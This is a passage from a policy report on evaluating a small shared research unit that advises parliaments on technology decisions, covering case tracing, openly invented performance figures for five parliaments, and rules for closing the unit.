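Evidence from smaller places is thinner. In Botswana, which has about 2.5 million people, 36 of the 54 elected members took a course on health evidence. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* reports that they liked it and asked for more, but the assessment covered only their short-term reactions. *Parliament Tracer Study Report 1* (2023) followed up with people who had taken earlier training, mostly members and research staff from Uganda, Benin and Ghana, and reached 48 of the 55 it looked for. A parliament of 20 would not need a sample, because it could interview every member for 20 minutes in one working day.

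None of these studies covers a chamber of 20 members. *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision‐making* (Nduku, Ategeka and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for a systematic review that pays special attention to low- and middle-income countries. The review's results would be worth looking for when setting up a unit.

### Tracing cases in a chamber of twenty

A legislature this small has too few members for vote statistics to reliably show whether briefings change votes. Suppose the unit briefs ten members, chosen at random, on a contract and leaves the other ten unbriefed. If three of the unbriefed members vote against the contract, at least nine of the briefed members would have to do the same for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

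Adding more votes helps very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point effect that Camp and colleagues found, an experiment would need about 1,460 observations in each group. With 10 members in each group, a chamber of 20 would have to repeat the experiment on 146 bills. Members of the same party also vote together, so 20 votes may amount to two independent decisions, and the unbriefed members will hear about the briefing from colleagues. Crowley and colleagues mention that collaborators in Texas ran the congressional programme with about 20 state legislators, so a programme of this kind is workable at that scale, even though its effect can't be measured there.

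Case tracing follows one decision from the first draft to the final text to find out what changed it. *Tracing the use of evaluations in legislative processes in Swiss cantonal parliaments* (Eberli 2018) is a precedent from small legislatures, since most Swiss cantons have fewer than a million people. Vogel and Punton collected reported examples of influence on policy, chose one or two credible ones in each country and checked them in further interviews. Choosing credible examples favours successes. To avoid this, a small parliament could trace its three largest technology decisions every year, whether or not anyone seemed to use the advisory paper.

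For the benefits contract, the tracer would compare the government's draft with the signed version. If the signed version has a new clause that stops the supplier from changing the AI model without consent, the tracer would look for the earliest document that contains the idea, and separately interview the member who raised it, the official who negotiated the contract and someone who opposed the change. If the paper came out on 3 May, a member questioned the minister on 10 May and the clause first appears in a draft of 20 May, the paper probably mattered. An April email from the official's records in which the company had already offered the clause would rule that out.

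Three interviews and a day reading the documents would take about three days per case. The person tracing each case should come from outside the unit, for example from the auditor general's office or another parliament's research service.

### Reading a year's figures from five parliaments

Suppose the unit of four analysts spends half of its 880 days on questions from individual parliaments and writes 49 papers in that time, at about nine days each. All the figures are invented.

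| Parliament | Technology decisions | Requests | Requests from the busiest member | Papers in time | Papers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 13 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 16 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| E | 12 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **64** | **49** | | **38** | **24** |

The totals look respectable, with 78% of the papers in time and about half of them used. But they hide four different problems.

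Parliament B has low demand, since members asked for papers on only two of the nine technology decisions they made that year. They used both papers, so quality is not the obstacle. The American pilot got its 79 requests partly because somebody visited each office to ask what it needed, and the director could do the same in B. Weak demand may have helped to close the US Office of Technology Assessment, so low demand in B deserves attention in the first year.

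C's members ask often and used three of the four papers that reached them in time, but the other seven papers were late. The log should record when each request arrived and when an analyst started on it. If members asked four days before the vote because the ministry had only just sent the contract, C needs a longer notice period, but if the requests waited in a queue, the unit is at fault.

In D, one member made 12 of the 14 requests. D's papers took about 126 days, 38 more than its share of 88, and may have delayed C's. This member could be a diligent opposition legislator in a chamber where nobody else asks questions, which is the kind of member the unit should help. The director should look at the subjects of the requests before treating them as capture. Papers on different ministries' contracts are probably scrutiny, but papers on one company that competes with the member's business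 are not. Either way, D should get no more than its share if another parliament is waiting.

E's members receive papers in time and ignore them, but the figures don't show why. The papers may be too long or in the wrong language, or party leaders may decide every vote beforehand. The contact would have to ask the members.

The board should see these figures without names. In a chamber of 20, everyone would know who the busiest member was, and ministers might find out what that member was working on before the papers came out.

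### When to end the arrangement

The partners should write their stopping rules into the founding memorandum, before anyone's job depends on the service continuing. A two-year trial shows whether papers arrive in time, but the first year is mostly spent on hiring and learning, so the memorandum should allow a third year before the partners decide whether to continue. Vogel and Punton considered even four years very short for observing changes in how governments behave. The rules below are therefore based mainly on requests, timing and use. The thresholds are judgements, and apply to years two and three together.

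| Result after three years | What to do |
|---|---|
| In most of the parliaments, members asked about fewer than one technology decision in four | Close the unit and go back to pooled staff at budget time |
| Fewer than half the papers arrived in time because the unit was slow | Go back to pooled staff, working to fixed dates |
| Fewer than half arrived in time because ministries sent documents late | Keep the unit for one more year and change the notice rules |
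| Members used fewer than one in five of the papers that arrived in time | Close the unit |
| One parliament made more than half the requests | That parliament hires its own analyst; the others decide whether they still need a unit |
| Members used the papers, but no traced case shows an answer or a changed decision | Keep the unit for two more years and give committees the power to demand answers; close it if nothing changes |

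In the last row, the unit gets more time because the analysts have done what they can. They cannot, for example, make up for Niue's committees being unable to summon people or papers.

If the invented year were typical, the unit would continue, but B and E should consider leaving. B consulted the unit on 22% of its decisions, and E used one paper in nine. They could give notice, keep their contacts and read the published papers for free. If half of the 600,000-euro budget went on these questions, each paper that a member used cost about 12,500 euros. The board should compare that with what a university or an independent evaluator would charge for the same work.

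An outside reviewer should apply the rules, and the unit should close unless the member parliaments vote to keep it. Otherwise it could continue for years because nobody wants to dismiss four colleagues. If it closes, the papers should stay online and each contact should keep the log of requests and decisions, since the next visiting budget team will need both.
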